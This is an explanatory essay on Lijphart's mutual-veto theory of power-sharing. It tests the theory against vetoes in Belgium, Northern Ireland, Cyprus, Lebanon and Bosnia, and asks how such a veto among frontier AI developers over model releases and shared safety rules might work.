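# A mutual veto among AI developers over frontier model releases, judged by Lijphart's theory of power-sharing

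## What is the mutual veto, and why did Lijphart expect it to be used rarely?

A mutual veto is a rule that lets every member of a power-sharing arrangement block a decision. Arend Lijphart, a Dutch-born political scientist, developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s while studying countries with deep religious, linguistic or ethnic divisions. He thought such countries could have stable democratic government if each major group could stop decisions that threatened it. He also thought the groups would seldom use this power, because they all held it and a group that blocked the others would have to expect them to block it in turn.

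A mutual veto among frontier AI developers would let each one stop the others' releases. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its day, and frontier developers are the companies that train such models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Release means making a model available outside the company that built it, while internal use means the company's own staff and systems run it. The veto might lead to a steadier and more careful pace of releases, or to paralysis. There appears to be no body in which developers hold such a veto, and no published proposal to give them one on Lijphart's pattern. Applying his theory to them is therefore an inference, and it has to start from what he claimed about religious and language groups.

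### Permanent minorities

Under majority rule, the losers of a vote put up with the result partly because they may win the next one. In *The Consensus Model of Democracy*, Lijphart (2012) named two conditions under which a country can shut the losers out of government and still be called democratic. One is that the main parties take turns in office, and the other is that their positions are close enough for the winners' policies to serve the losers' voters reasonably well. The British Labour party was in opposition from 1979 to 1997, but Lijphart did not count this as a failure of democracy, because Britain was a fairly homogeneous society whose major parties usually stayed near the centre.

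Neither condition holds in what he called a plural society, where religion, language or ethnicity separates people into lasting communities, or segments, with their own parties, interest groups and newspapers. Voters rarely cross from one segment's party to another's, so an election comes close to a headcount. In *Conflict Management in Plural Societies*, Butenschøn (1985) reports Lijphart's view that in the extreme case an election is simply a census of the segments. A segment with a third of the population loses this year's vote and can expect to lose in ten years too. Horowitz (2014) rejects much of Lijphart's remedy but shares his diagnosis, writing that an ethnic party with a majority can dominate the minorities "seemingly in perpetuity".

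Lijphart's standard example is Northern Ireland, where the Unionist party, which represented the Protestant majority, won every election and formed every government between 1921 and 1972. Catholic protests in the late 1960s grew into civil war, and London imposed direct rule. In *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000*, Lijphart (2002) accepted the political scientist Ian Lustick's objection that a cohesive majority in firm control can keep a divided country stable for a time, as happened in Northern Ireland for four decades. But Lijphart doubted that such control was democratic or that it could last.

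### The veto among the four elements

His alternative was consociation, a system in which the leaders of all major segments share power. It has four elements.

The grand coalition brings the leaders of all significant segments into government together. This can happen in a cabinet, as in Switzerland, where from 1959 a fixed formula divided the seven seats of the executive among four parties. It can also happen elsewhere. The Dutch segments never all sat in one cabinet and did much of their joint work in bodies such as the Social and Economic Council. Proportionality shares out civil-service jobs, public money and usually parliamentary seats according to the size of each segment. Segmental autonomy lets each segment decide the matters that concern it alone, which Lijphart, as quoted by Butenschøn, calls "rule by the minority over itself in the area of the minority's exclusive concern". The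 mutual veto lets any one segment block a decision on important matters common to all segments by declaring its opposition.

A seat in the coalition gives a minority a voice, and proportionality gives it a fair share of the votes, but without a veto the other members can still combine to outvote it. Herenda (2020), in *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Democracies*, adds that a grand coalition is a political fact, with no formal rule to prevent some partners from outvoting another. Lijphart justifies the veto in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977) by arguing that when a minority loses on something vital to it, the defeat "will be regarded as unacceptable and will endanger intersegmental elite cooperation" (quoted in *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies*, 2025). On this argument, the veto protects both the minority and the coalition itself, which a majority could damage by winning.

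The mutual veto was intended only for matters important enough to a group to count as its "vital" interests, not for ordinary business. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* describes two kinds of vital interest: those a community regards as basic to its identity, such as language or religion, and those fundamental to its members' chances in life, such as schooling, housing or work.

Autonomy reduces the need for vetoes by letting each segment decide some matters for itself. If each segment runs its own schools, the common government sets no school curriculum that anyone would need to veto. Haymond (2020), in *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Legislatures*, considers autonomy perhaps the most important consideration when designing a veto, and ranks it beside the grand coalition as a primary element. Butenschøn and Herenda rank only the coalition first and treat the other three elements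 as auxiliaries. Both accounts treat the veto as secondary. So when Lijphart predicted that groups would rarely use their vetoes, he had in mind groups that already governed together, divided posts and money by an agreed rule, and had taken many of their worst quarrels off the common agenda.

### From Calhoun to the Dutch pillars

The idea of giving each interest a veto is older than consociation. John C. Calhoun, an American senator and vice president who died in 1850, argued in his *Disquisition on Government* that a constitutional democracy lets the majority trample on minorities. According to the textbook chapter *John C. Calhoun and the Need for Concurrent Majorities*, he considered the popular vote the most important check on government, but not a sufficient one. Instead of a "numerical majority", which only counts individuals, he wanted a "concurrent majority", in which each major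 interest in society would have to agree before government could act on an important matter. Littlejohn (2018), in *John C. Calhoun, Prophet*, describes this as giving each interest a kind of veto, and finds Calhoun's criticism of majorities much more persuasive than his case for the alternative. A veto protects whatever its holder values by preserving the status quo, and Calhoun, who defended slavery, most wanted to protect the interests of the slaveholding South.

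Lijphart's first work on power-sharing was a study of the Netherlands, published in 1968 in an English and a Dutch version. Between 1917 and 1967, Dutch Catholics, Protestants, socialists and liberals lived largely in separate organisations, which the Dutch called pillars, yet their leaders kept the country calm. The Dutch version, *Verzuiling, pacificatie en kentering in de Nederlandse politiek* (Lijphart, 1968), explained this by seven unwritten rules of the game, which Lijphart inferred from how the leaders behaved, above all in crises.

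One of Lijphart's examples is the government's proposal to regulate football pools, made in 1960 and again in 1964, which the Protestant pillar opposed on principle. The other pillars had the votes to pass it, but they limited the stakes and set a fairly low top prize to reconcile the minority. One of the Protestant parties could then stay in the cabinet. Another example is the cabinet crisis of 1951, when the Labour party wanted a different policy on New Guinea from its partners. The four parties put the issue "in the icebox", as the Dutch expression had it, and went on governing together.

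Lijphart wrote that this practice had much in common with Calhoun's concurrent majority, because on questions that a pillar considered vital, the others made no decision without its consent or substantial concessions to it. He added, though later accounts tend to omit this, that the practice was not an absolute veto, which ends a proposal. A minority could not stop politics altogether. The majority decided, but it consulted the minority first and did not simply override it. The pillars did not have a suspensive veto either, which delays a proposal for a fixed time or sends it back for review, but they had a strong expectation that the others would listen. Lijphart already thought that policymaking would soon have stalled if the pillars had always agreed to disagree, so the icebox suited only questions that could wait.

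In 1969 Lijphart turned the Dutch findings into a general type of government, which he called "consociational democracy". Butenschøn quotes the definition, which begins "government by elite cartel". Political scientists of the day expected fragmented societies to have unstable governments, and Lijphart wanted to explain why the Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland and Austria were fragmented but stable. He put their stability down to deliberate cooperation among the leaders. By 1977, in *Democracy in Plural Societies*, he was recommending the system to divided countries elsewhere, with the mutual veto as one of its four named elements. Constitution-writers could now adopt what had been a habit of consultation among Dutch politicians.

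The veto was not an obvious part of the power-sharing model. Lijphart regarded the economist Arthur Lewis as the first modern scholar to analyse the model, in a 1965 book on West Africa. He credited Lewis with recommending broad coalitions, proportional elections and autonomy for ethnic groups, but not a veto.

### Formal and informal vetoes

For Lijphart, the veto could be an informal understanding as well as a written law. In a 1997 lecture, *Consensus and Consensus Democracy* (Lijphart, 1998), he listed eleven countries whose leaders had set up power-sharing, from Canada in 1840 to South Africa in 1994, most of them at a time of great tension or violence. He said all eleven systems included a "formal or informal" minority veto on the most vital matters.

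A formal veto is written into a constitution, a statute or a rule of procedure. In Belgium, laws on the powers of the regions and language communities need two-thirds of both houses of parliament and a majority within each language group, so the French-speaking minority can stop them. An informal veto is an understanding, as in the Netherlands. Haymond describes a case in between, in which a group has enough votes to block a law although no rule mentions a veto. If two groups each hold 50 seats in a 100-seat legislature and a law needs 75 votes, any 26 members of either group can stop it by voting against it.

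The difference affects how often one should expect a veto. In the football-pools case, the majority could have won but chose to make concessions. Under a formal veto, the majority's goodwill matters less, and restraint has to come from the minority's leaders, who can stop the law. Dutch experience is good evidence that majorities can show restraint, but much weaker evidence of how a minority behaves once it has a legal right to block, which is the situation Lijphart's 1977 argument had to cover.

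### Three reasons for restraint

The obvious objection to a mutual veto is that it replaces majority tyranny with minority tyranny. If one of four segments can block a law the other three want, it can hold up the whole country until it gets its way. In his 1977 book, Lijphart answered with three reasons to expect that the veto would rarely be used, and Herenda restates them.

Lijphart's first reason was the risk of retaliation. The veto is mutual, so the majority segment holds it too, and a group that blocks can be blocked in return. Suppose a Catholic party blocks a housing law that the Protestants want, and the next year needs Protestant consent for hospital subsidies. A leader who thinks ahead will weigh the gain from blocking the housing law against what the party may lose when its own proposals come up, and will save the veto for cases where the gain is large. The threat of retaliation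 does little to deter a party that wants nothing from the common government later.

Lijphart's next reason was security. The threat of retaliation discourages a minority from using its veto, while security removes part of its motive for doing so. A minority without a veto has to treat each proposal as a possible first step towards its own subjection, so it has to fight early. Once it knows it can stop a real attack on its language or schools, it can let doubtful proposals through. In Herenda's account, the mere possibility of a veto gives the minority a sense of safety, and that ought to be enough.

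Lijphart's last reason for expecting few vetoes was the risk of deadlock. If every segment vetoes freely, government stops and they all suffer. He expected leaders to foresee this and take care. Summaries differ on what this restraint requires. Haymond attributes it to the "good will" of leaders, whereas in Herenda's version they need only recognise that deadlock would hurt their own side too. The second reading requires less of politicians and is more useful for groups that do not like each other. The Dutch leaders of 1968 perhaps had some of both. Lijphart listed a businesslike attitude to politics first among their unwritten rules, and quoted his colleague Hans Daalder on their determination "that the job should not be allowed to suffer".

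Herenda points out that Lijphart argued mainly from theory and was writing in the 1970s, before formal vetoes spread and before parties began to abuse them. Lijphart's claims were not findings about how such vetoes had performed, and Herenda thinks Lijphart underestimated the danger.

Lijphart's later wording was more guarded. In 1990 he called the veto the "ultimate weapon" of a minority. Kelleher (2005) repeats the phrase in *Minority Veto Rights in Power Sharing Systems* and warns that groups should keep the veto for the last resort. In 1996, in a line that Haymond quotes, Lijphart wrote that the arrangement works best if the veto "does not have to be used very often". In 1977 he expected rare use to follow from the design, but by 1996 it reads more like a condition for the design to succeed.

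Critics particularly dispute the argument from security. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* draws on Horowitz's point that a veto limited to vital interests gives parties a reason to describe more and more of their concerns as vital. If he is right, holding a veto does not calm a group's leaders, who learn to present their concerns as vital so that they can use it.

### Two predictions

Lijphart's reasons imply that groups will rarely use their vetoes, and that when one group does block something, the others will block something that group wants in return, because a threat of retaliation that nobody carries out would soon stop deterring anyone. Both predictions can be checked against the record of countries with vetoes.

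A mutual veto requires only that each group can block decisions. If the groups in a parliament veto one another's bills every week, they still have a mutual veto, but Lijphart's expectation that they would use it rarely was wrong. Popular summaries of the theory often make the theory impossible to test by including his predictions in the definition, so that a veto counts as mutual only if a minority is unlikely to use it successfully and using it provokes a veto in reply.

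Groups can also retaliate as predicted without vetoes becoming rare. If every veto draws another in reply, vetoes will be common. Lijphart's expectation that they will be rare depends on groups fearing retaliation enough that they hardly ever have to retaliate.

A low number of vetoes may mean that minorities hold back, as Lijphart hoped. But it may also mean that majorities never propose the bills they expect to be vetoed, or that they water them down beforehand, as the Dutch parties did with the football pools. The minority changed that law without anyone casting a veto. To tell which explanation is right, one has to know what the majority originally wanted to propose, and voting records do not contain that.

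### Release vetoes and rule vetoes

Among AI developers, "a veto" could mean two things. A release veto lets one developer block another's release. A rule veto lets one developer block a change in the standards that bind all members, such as the safety tests a model must pass before release.

The rule veto is closer to Lijphart's mutual veto than the release veto is. His segments vetoed common decisions, mostly laws that would apply to everyone, and each segment ran its own affairs. A release veto covers a decision that a developer may well regard as its own affair, much as a Catholic pillar regarded its schools. Rivals would answer that a model's release is a common matter because a dangerous model harms people far beyond the company that made it. Lijphart's theory distinguishes common matters from separate ones, but it does not settle which kind a model release is.

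The two vetoes also have different effects. Suppose that three developers, A, B and C, belong to such a body and that A has a new model ready. If B casts a release veto, A cannot release the model but can still use it internally. If A and B instead want a stricter safety test and C casts a rule veto, the old test stays in force and A can release its model under it. A veto by C would also block a proposal to loosen the test, so a rule veto promotes caution only when the existing rules are cautious.

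## How have group vetoes worked in divided states?

Lijphart predicted that groups would seldom use their vetoes, and that when one group did, the others would block something in return. Belgium, Northern Ireland, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cyprus and Lebanon have had vetoes of roughly the kind he described, with very different results. French speakers in Belgium have hardly used theirs, while unionists in Northern Ireland have used theirs dozens of times. In Cyprus, the shared government broke down after about three years. Northern Ireland is the best place to test his predictions, because its politicians have to sign their vetoes in public.

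### Belgium's alarm bell

Members of Belgium's federal parliament sit in a Dutch-speaking and a French-speaking language group, and the Dutch speakers are the majority. Under Article 54 of the constitution, either group can suspend a bill through the "alarm bell" procedure (English text in Constitute Project, *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)*, 2025). Three-quarters of the group's members must sign a motion arguing that the bill could seriously damage relations between the communities. The cabinet then has thirty days to give its opinion, after which parliament takes up the bill again, perhaps amended. A group can use the procedure only once on the same bill.

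This is a suspensive veto, so the majority can still pass its bill after a month. But the veto gives French speakers more than a delay, because it moves the dispute to a cabinet in which the two language groups have equal numbers of ministers. te.gob.mx's *Report on Electoral Rules and Affirmative Action for National Minorities´ Participation* lists this rule among Belgium's protections for both communities. French speakers who would lose a vote in parliament can negotiate as equals in the cabinet, and Dutch speakers who insist on the bill put their own coalition at risk.

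CPCP (2019), a Belgian civic-education centre, describes the alarm bell as mainly a deterrent, meant to discourage the Dutch-speaking majority from drafting laws that harm French speakers. French-speaking parties did use it on 29 April 2010, to try to stop a bill to split B-H-V, a constituency made up of Brussels and some of its Flemish suburbs. The constituency let French speakers in those suburbs vote for Brussels politicians. According to *Belgium Alarm bell sounded* (2010), the government had already fallen, so the veto came late in a crisis that had other causes. The parties split the constituency by agreement in 2012.

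The alarm bell has rarely been used, as Lijphart would have expected, but deterrence is only one possible reason. Article 54 does not apply to laws on the powers of the regions and language communities, but French speakers can already vote those down. CPCP describes a separate procedure for conflicts of interest, in which a committee with equal numbers of federal and regional or community representatives tries to settle the dispute. Some disagreements never reach a bill, so they do not show up in a count of alarm bells. Veny and Warnez (2014), two lawyers at Ghent University, explain that Belgium had not ratified the Council of Europe's convention on national minorities because its two main language groups could not agree on what "minority" means.

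Belgium also has a separate "ideological" alarm bell in the parliaments of its language communities, which protects religious and philosophical minorities. A speaker in the Belgian Senate's 2019–20 session said that, before the case then under discussion, it had last been used in 1985. In December 2025 the federal cabinet approved draft laws to abolish this procedure, according to the government announcement *Abrogation de la procédure de sonnette d'alarme dans les parlements des Communautés* (news.belgium.be, 2025). The drafts do not affect the language groups' alarm bell in the federal parliament.

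### Northern Ireland's 115 petitions

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 gave Northern Ireland a power-sharing assembly and executive, usually known as Stormont after the estate where they meet. Assembly members (MLAs) declare themselves unionist, nationalist or other. Unionists want to remain in the United Kingdom and nationalists want a united Ireland. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) and the nationalist Sinn Féin have been the dominant parties for most of the time since 2007.

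The assembly decides most matters by simple majority, but a "petition of concern" raises the requirement to cross-community support. Under the original rules, any 30 MLAs could sign a petition on any subject. According to agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion*, the measure then needs either a majority among both the unionists and the nationalists who vote, or 60% of all votes, including at least 40% of the votes in each bloc. It therefore fails if more than 60% of one bloc votes against it, however many other members support it, so a petition backed by a united bloc works as an absolute veto.

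The negotiators of 1998 intended a narrower use for the petition of concern. CAJ, a Belfast human rights organisation, explains in its *Briefing note on the Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern)* (2021) that they linked the petition to a special committee, which was to check measures against human rights and equality standards. The parties never properly implemented that check, and MLAs could petition without meeting any objective test.

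The threshold of 30 signatures also favoured the DUP. After the 2011 election it had 38 of the 108 seats and Sinn Féin had 29, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *additional info on petitions of concern*. The DUP could therefore petition alone, but Sinn Féin needed at least one signature from elsewhere. In 2013 Sinn Féin tried to block a bill that barred people with serious convictions from working as ministers' special advisers. The SDLP, the smaller nationalist party, refused to sign, which left Sinn Féin one signature short, according to BBC News' *Petitions of concern*.

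The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* has the fullest count for the 2011–2016 term. The assembly's staff do not record which party brings a petition, so the journalists matched signatures to party membership by hand and asked the parties to check the result. DUP members signed 86 of the 115 petitions, and the party brought 82 of those alone. Sinn Féin and SDLP members signed 29 each. Members of the small Alliance and Green parties signed a few. Another three Sinn Féin petitions failed because they had fewer than 30 signatures.

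There were fewer disputes than petitions, because MLAs can petition separately against every amendment to a bill. The 115 petitions covered 31 bills and motions, or about six a year, and 84% of the petitions concerned 14 pieces of legislation. In 2015 there were 60 petitions, largely because of a welfare reform bill on which the DUP opposed 47 amendments.

Six disputed matters a year is still much more than last-resort use, and many of them had little to do with protecting a community. In November 2015 MLAs voted for same-sex marriage by 53 to 52, but a DUP petition blocked it. MLAs also used petitions to protect colleagues in both the DUP and Sinn Féin from punishment. The assembly's standards commissioner complained that he had found five members guilty of misconduct since 2012 and that petitions had spared three of them.

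Alex Schwartz, a law lecturer who studied the petitions, told The Detail that he worried more about how they were used than how often. He had also found that the assembly passed 86 laws between 2007 and his 2014 paper, while the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto, passed only 15 more. Frequent vetoes had evidently not paralysed lawmaking. But a count of laws doesn't measure their importance or show which proposals ministers had given up.

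The dispute over the welfare bill came closest to an exchange of vetoes in this period. After the DUP blocked dozens of amendments, Sinn Féin, the SDLP and the Greens used petitions against the bill itself at its final stages. The three parties said they were worried about the bill's effect on their constituents, and having failed to change it, they had good reason to oppose it whether or not they were also retaliating. The dispute ended with the Fresh Start Agreement of November 2015, after which the House of Commons approved revised reforms.

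In the same agreement, the DUP and Sinn Féin promised to petition only in "exceptional circumstances" and to explain what harm they feared. They were supposed to send the new protocol to the speaker within a month but had not done so ten months later. In 2014, an assembly committee had considered tighter rules, such as limits on the subjects petitions could cover, but its members could not agree on any.

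### Leaving the executive

A large party at Stormont has a veto more powerful than the petition of concern, because it can bring down the executive. The First Minister and deputy First Minister, one from each of the main blocs, hold a joint office, and if one resigns the other loses the post too. Before the 2022 reform, the parties had only seven days after a resignation to nominate replacements (UK Parliament, *Explanatory Notes*, 2021).

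Sinn Féin withdrew in January 2017, in a dispute over a costly renewable-heating scheme, and the executive did not return until January 2020. The DUP withdrew in February 2022 in protest at post-Brexit checks on goods arriving from Great Britain. It stayed out after the election that May, and in January 2024 the UK parliament was still extending the time for appointing ministers, as Westminster Brief's *Northern Ireland (Executive Formation) Act 2024* (2024) records. The executive returned in February 2024. Northern Ireland went without a functioning executive for about five of those seven years.

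These withdrawals did far more damage than the 115 petitions. While the executive was not functioning, civil servants had to run departments without ministers, and no party could get a new programme through the assembly. Both main parties used this power, but five years apart and over unrelated disputes, so there is little reason to think the DUP withdrew in response to Sinn Féin's withdrawal.

### Vetoes that petition counts miss

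When the executive returned in January 2020, the parties promised, in a deal called New Decade, New Approach, to use petitions only as a last resort. At first they seemed to keep their word. *The First Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism* (Northern Ireland Office, 2020) found that MLAs had lodged no petitions between 11 January and 10 July that year. Ministers attributed this to a "positive and collaborative spirit", though they noted that the pandemic had reduced the number of full sittings.

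During those six months the DUP forced four cross-community votes inside the executive, according to figures CAJ obtained through freedom of information requests. Since the St Andrews Agreement of 2006, ministers have had to bring most significant or controversial decisions to the whole executive, where any three ministers can demand such a vote. Three of the four votes, in April 2020, were on early medical abortion during the pandemic, and one in June was on asking for a longer Brexit transition. In November the DUP used the procedure twice more, to oppose the health minister's Covid measures.

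That made six uses in less than a year, as many as in the whole 2011–2016 term. CAJ suggests that politicians may have moved from the petition to this "St Andrews veto". The evidence for this is thin, because the six votes concerned only three subjects, two of which arose from the pandemic. But the votes do show that vetoes continued during a period without petitions.

Either the First Minister or the deputy First Minister could block a decision even less visibly by keeping it off the executive's agenda, because both had to agree to each item. According to CAJ, the finance minister tried to table a draft budget on 10 December 2020 and could not get it discussed until 18 January. The communities minister said the DUP had kept changes to welfare law off the agenda 17 times. The parties had once agreed that no one should hold up an item for more than three meetings, but they never wrote this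 into the binding code for ministers. The Executive Office refused to tell CAJ how often this veto had been used.

Vetoes are hardest to count when they stop a minister from proposing anything. CAJ calls the recorded St Andrews votes the "tip of the iceberg" because ministers will not pursue policies that they know others will block. This is plausible, but CAJ was lobbying for reform and listed no abandoned proposals, so its evidence does not show how many there were. Even a complete list would not distinguish obstruction from early concessions like those in the Netherlands.

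*Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026), on the Northern Irish politics site Slugger O'Toole, described parties still trading blame over who was blocking what in the executive.

### The 2022 reform

The UK parliament turned part of the 2020 deal into law with the *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022*. A petition of concern still needs 30 signatures, but a single party can no longer supply them all. After a 14-day wait, 30 members must confirm the petition. Members may not petition against the punishment of an MLA or minister, or against a bill when the assembly votes on its general principles. The speaker and deputy speakers may not sign.

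The assembly had shrunk from 108 to 90 members by then, so 30 signatures meant a third of the members instead of just over a quarter. The requirement for a second party probably matters more. Schwartz explained why at a Belfast seminar covered in Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland's community veto problem been solved?* (2026), using the veto-player model, in which every actor whose consent is necessary narrows the range of policies that can pass. A party that needs a partner to petition is no longer such an actor by itself, so more policies can pass.

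The reform was slow to take full effect. Under the 2020 deal, petitions were not supposed to apply to motions without legal or procedural effect, but the assembly had to write that exclusion into its standing orders. It had not done so by January 2026, when the DUP led a petition against a non-binding Sinn Féin motion asking for observer status in the European Parliament. The smaller unionist parties, the UUP and the TUV, supported the petition, and the motion fell. Opposition leader Matthew O'Toole called the petition an abuse of power in an SDLP statement, *O'Toole* (2026).

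According to agendaNi, this was the first successful petition since the same-sex marriage vote in November 2015. Northern Ireland had no working executive for about half of the ten years in between, so the reform should not be credited with a decade of restraint. In May 2026 a committee was still drafting the missing standing order. The 2020 deal required every petition to include a statement of reasons, but the committee asked its lawyers to make that statement voluntary, according to the minutes in the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Committee on Procedures* (2026).

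The reform also did not change the cross-community vote itself, which gives less weight to members who are neither unionist nor nationalist. Schwartz measured this effect with two indices of voting power. Both measure how often a party's support turns defeat into victory, assuming that every possible combination of parties voting for a measure is equally likely. The Penrose index expresses this as a share of all combinations of the other parties, while the Banzhaf index expresses it relative to the other parties' power.

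Suppose an assembly has a unionist party with 40 seats, a nationalist party with 40 and a neutral party with 20. Under simple majority rule, any two of them can pass a law. For each party, the other two can split between for and against in four ways, and its own vote decides the outcome in two of them, so all three have a Penrose score of 50%. Under cross-community voting, the unionists and nationalists must both agree, and their combined 80 seats are enough to pass a law without the neutral party. The neutral party's score therefore falls to zero, while the other two parties' scores stay at 50%.

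Schwartz's estimates for Stormont since 2016 show a similar but less extreme pattern. The Alliance Party, which belongs to neither bloc, loses about 41 percentage points of absolute voting power and 24 points of relative power when the assembly switches to cross-community voting. Sinn Féin used to gain from the switch, but it now loses in absolute terms, and only the DUP still benefits. In practice, parties do not form every combination equally often, so these figures measure how the rules distribute power, not how often Alliance loses a vote.

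### The parade dispute of 2026

The clearest case of a politician threatening vetoes as retaliation came in autumn 2026 and began with a parade associated with the Garvaghy Road in Portadown on 27 September. The DUP accused Sinn Féin representatives and others of blocking the road in defiance of the police and courts. The Irish Times' *Stormont staggers on, but this is a dangerous moment for Northern Ireland* (2026) reported little appetite at the end of September for bringing down the executive. A month later, the same paper's *Second DUP politician calls for collapse of Stormont* (2026) reported that two DUP politicians wanted their party to withdraw its deputy First Minister.

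The DUP chose to stay in the executive and obstruct Sinn Féin. In a statement on 29 October, quoted in Love Ballymena's *DUP threatens to block Sinn Féin business at Stormont* (2026), it promised to "thwart the Sinn Fein agenda", partly through petitions of concern. It said it would not collapse the executive, because that would hand decisions back to the UK government.

In November the DUP petitioned against a Sinn Féin member's bill that would have required the education department to plan how to staff Irish-medium schools, where pupils are taught in Irish. The UUP signed the petition and the TUV backed it. After the 14 days, 43 of the 73 MLAs present voted for the bill on 24 November, according to *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* on the Irish-language news site Tuairisc.ie. Without the petition, that majority would have passed the bill, but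 it lacked cross-community support and fell.

The DUP's leader, Gavin Robinson, linked the petition to Sinn Féin's "arrogance" over the parade. But in the assembly debate a DUP colleague said "nobody is being punished", and the UUP leader said he had opposed the bill from the start because it duplicated work already under way and cost too much. By its leader's own account the DUP was retaliating, but it and its allies probably had other reasons to dislike the bill too. The DUP also did not block every Sinn Féin bill. On 10 November the assembly voted 49 to 24 to pass one that helps low-income families pay for meals in the school holidays. No petition stopped that bill, although the DUP education minister had called it "fiscally reckless".

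The two-party rule prevented none of this, because the DUP found a partner within its own bloc. Schwartz wants the rules to take account of a petition's subject as well. He suggested presuming that a petition is legitimate when it concerns matters such as flags, language or national identity, unless there is no appreciable harm to another community. He thought the petition against the Irish-medium bill might fail that test, because the bill's alleged harm to unionists looked "strained".

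### Bosnia, Cyprus and Lebanon

Bosnia and Herzegovina has two vetoes, the entity vote and the vital national interest veto. Since the 1995 peace settlement, the country has consisted of two entities, the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and Republika Srpska. The entity vote lets members of the state parliament from either entity block a law on any subject if enough of them oppose it. The vital national interest veto lets Bosniak, Croat and Serb delegates object that a measure harms their people. As Schwartz described it at the Belfast seminar, that objection goes first to conciliation and then to the Constitutional Court, which requires proof of actual harm to uphold it. Politicians who want to stop a law have good reason to prefer the entity vote, because it does not require them to prove anything. A low number of vital interest vetoes would therefore be weak evidence of restraint.

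Cyprus is the clearest failure among the five. Its 1960 constitution gave the Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president vetoes over foreign affairs, defence and security. Tax laws needed separate majorities among the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members of parliament. The vice-president vetoed a plan for a mixed army, and Turkish Cypriot members refused to renew tax laws, partly to press the Greek Cypriots on other promises in the constitution, such as the Turkish Cypriot share of civil-service jobs. In late 1963 President Makarios proposed removing the vetoes and separate majorities. Fighting broke out that December, and Turkish Cypriots stopped taking part in the government. The two communities still disagree about whether the Turkish Cypriots left by choice or were forced out.

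In Lebanon, a bloc with more than a third of the cabinet's ministers has a veto known as the "blocking third". It can stop major decisions, and it can bring down the government by resigning. Any alliance that wins enough seats can use this power, even one that crosses religious lines. In January 2011 the Shia party Hezbollah and its allies brought down Saad Hariri's government by leaving the cabinet in a dispute over the international tribunal on the murder of his father, the former prime minister Rafik Hariri. As with the withdrawals at Stormont, the damage came from a single decision to leave, which a count of blocked laws would not include.

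### Frequency and retaliation compared

| Veto | Recorded use | Evidence of retaliation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium: alarm bell | Rare; French speakers used it in April 2010 | Deterrence assumed | Delay, then an agreed settlement in 2012 |
| Northern Ireland: petitions, 2011–16 | 115 petitions on 31 bills and motions; DUP members signed 86 | Possible over the welfare bill, but not documented | Some measures fell; the assembly went on passing laws |
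| Northern Ireland: votes in the executive, 2020 | Six, all forced by the DUP | None documented | Abortion, Covid and Brexit proposals blocked |
| Northern Ireland: petitions, 2026 | Used in January and November | The DUP threatened it openly over a parade | An EU motion and an Irish-medium schools bill fell |
| Northern Ireland: leaving the executive | Sinn Féin in 2017, the DUP in 2022 | None documented; the disputes were unrelated | About five years without a working executive |
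| Bosnia: entity vote and vital interest veto | Requires a separate count for each | Not established | Vital interest claims can go to the Constitutional Court |
| Cyprus: executive vetoes and separate majorities, 1960–63 | Used on the army and on taxes | Tax votes served as pressure over other disputes | Power-sharing broke down in December 1963 |
| Lebanon: blocking third | Mass resignation in January 2011 | Dispute over a tribunal, not a reply to a veto | The government fell |

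Lijphart predicted that groups would rarely use their vetoes. Northern Ireland is evidence against this, at least for the years when one party could petition alone. Belgium fits the prediction, although French speakers may rarely use the alarm bell because they have other ways to stop a law.

His other prediction is harder to judge. Politicians used vetoes to punish or pressure the other side over a parade in Northern Ireland in 2026 and over unkept promises in Cyprus, but in neither case were they retaliating for an earlier veto. To find out whether fear of retaliation kept other leaders from blocking, researchers would need party minutes, memoirs and interviews, because voting records do not show leaders' motives.

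## What decides whether a veto steadies a government or paralyses it?

Lijphart's theory would attribute the contrast between Belgium and Northern Ireland to how much restraint their leaders showed. The political scientist George Tsebelis starts instead from what each member of a government wants and what happens if they cannot agree, without assuming any restraint. Ganghof (2003) describes the premise that all such theories share, which is that whoever has a veto will use it to block policies that go against her interests.

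Tsebelis also distinguishes stable policy from stable government. In his 1995 article, *Decision Making in Political Systems*, he argues that stable policy tends to make governments unstable, because a cabinet that cannot change a failing policy may fall. A veto can therefore keep laws in place while weakening the government. Tsebelis does not judge whether stable policy is good, since that depends on whether one likes the policy.

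### Three parties on a line

Tsebelis defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is needed for a change. Suppose that three parties must agree unanimously on how much power to give a country's regions, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full self-government). Party A wants 0.2, party B wants 0.5 and party C wants 0.9, and each prefers options closer to its own position. If the current level is 0.6, C will veto any cut, while A and B will veto any increase. The parties can't agree to change any level from 0.2 to 0.9, because every move would take the policy further from what either A or C wants.

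When the current level is outside that range, they can agree to change it, though perhaps only slightly. If it is 0.1, all three want a higher level. A prefers 0.2, so it will accept anything below 0.3, which is as far above its preferred point as 0.1 is below it. B and C would accept higher levels, but A would veto them. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that can replace the current one its "winset", which here runs from 0.1 to 0.3.

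Majority rule would make the level much easier to change. If it is 0.8, A and B can outvote C and lower it to 0.5, but under unanimity C can keep it at 0.8.

Adding a member with a veto can never make change easier, because the newcomer can block a proposal but cannot overrule anyone. It doesn't always make change harder, though. A fourth party at 0.6 would make no difference, since A or C already blocks everything it would block. A fourth party at 0 would extend the frozen range to 0 through 0.9.

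The distance between parties can matter more than their number. Ten parties spread between 0.4 and 0.6 on a policy scale can block any change to a policy within a range only 0.2 wide, while two parties at 0.1 and 0.9 can do so across a range four times as wide. Tsebelis adds that when a decision involves several issues, disagreement within a party gives a proposer more chance of finding a version that most of its members will accept.

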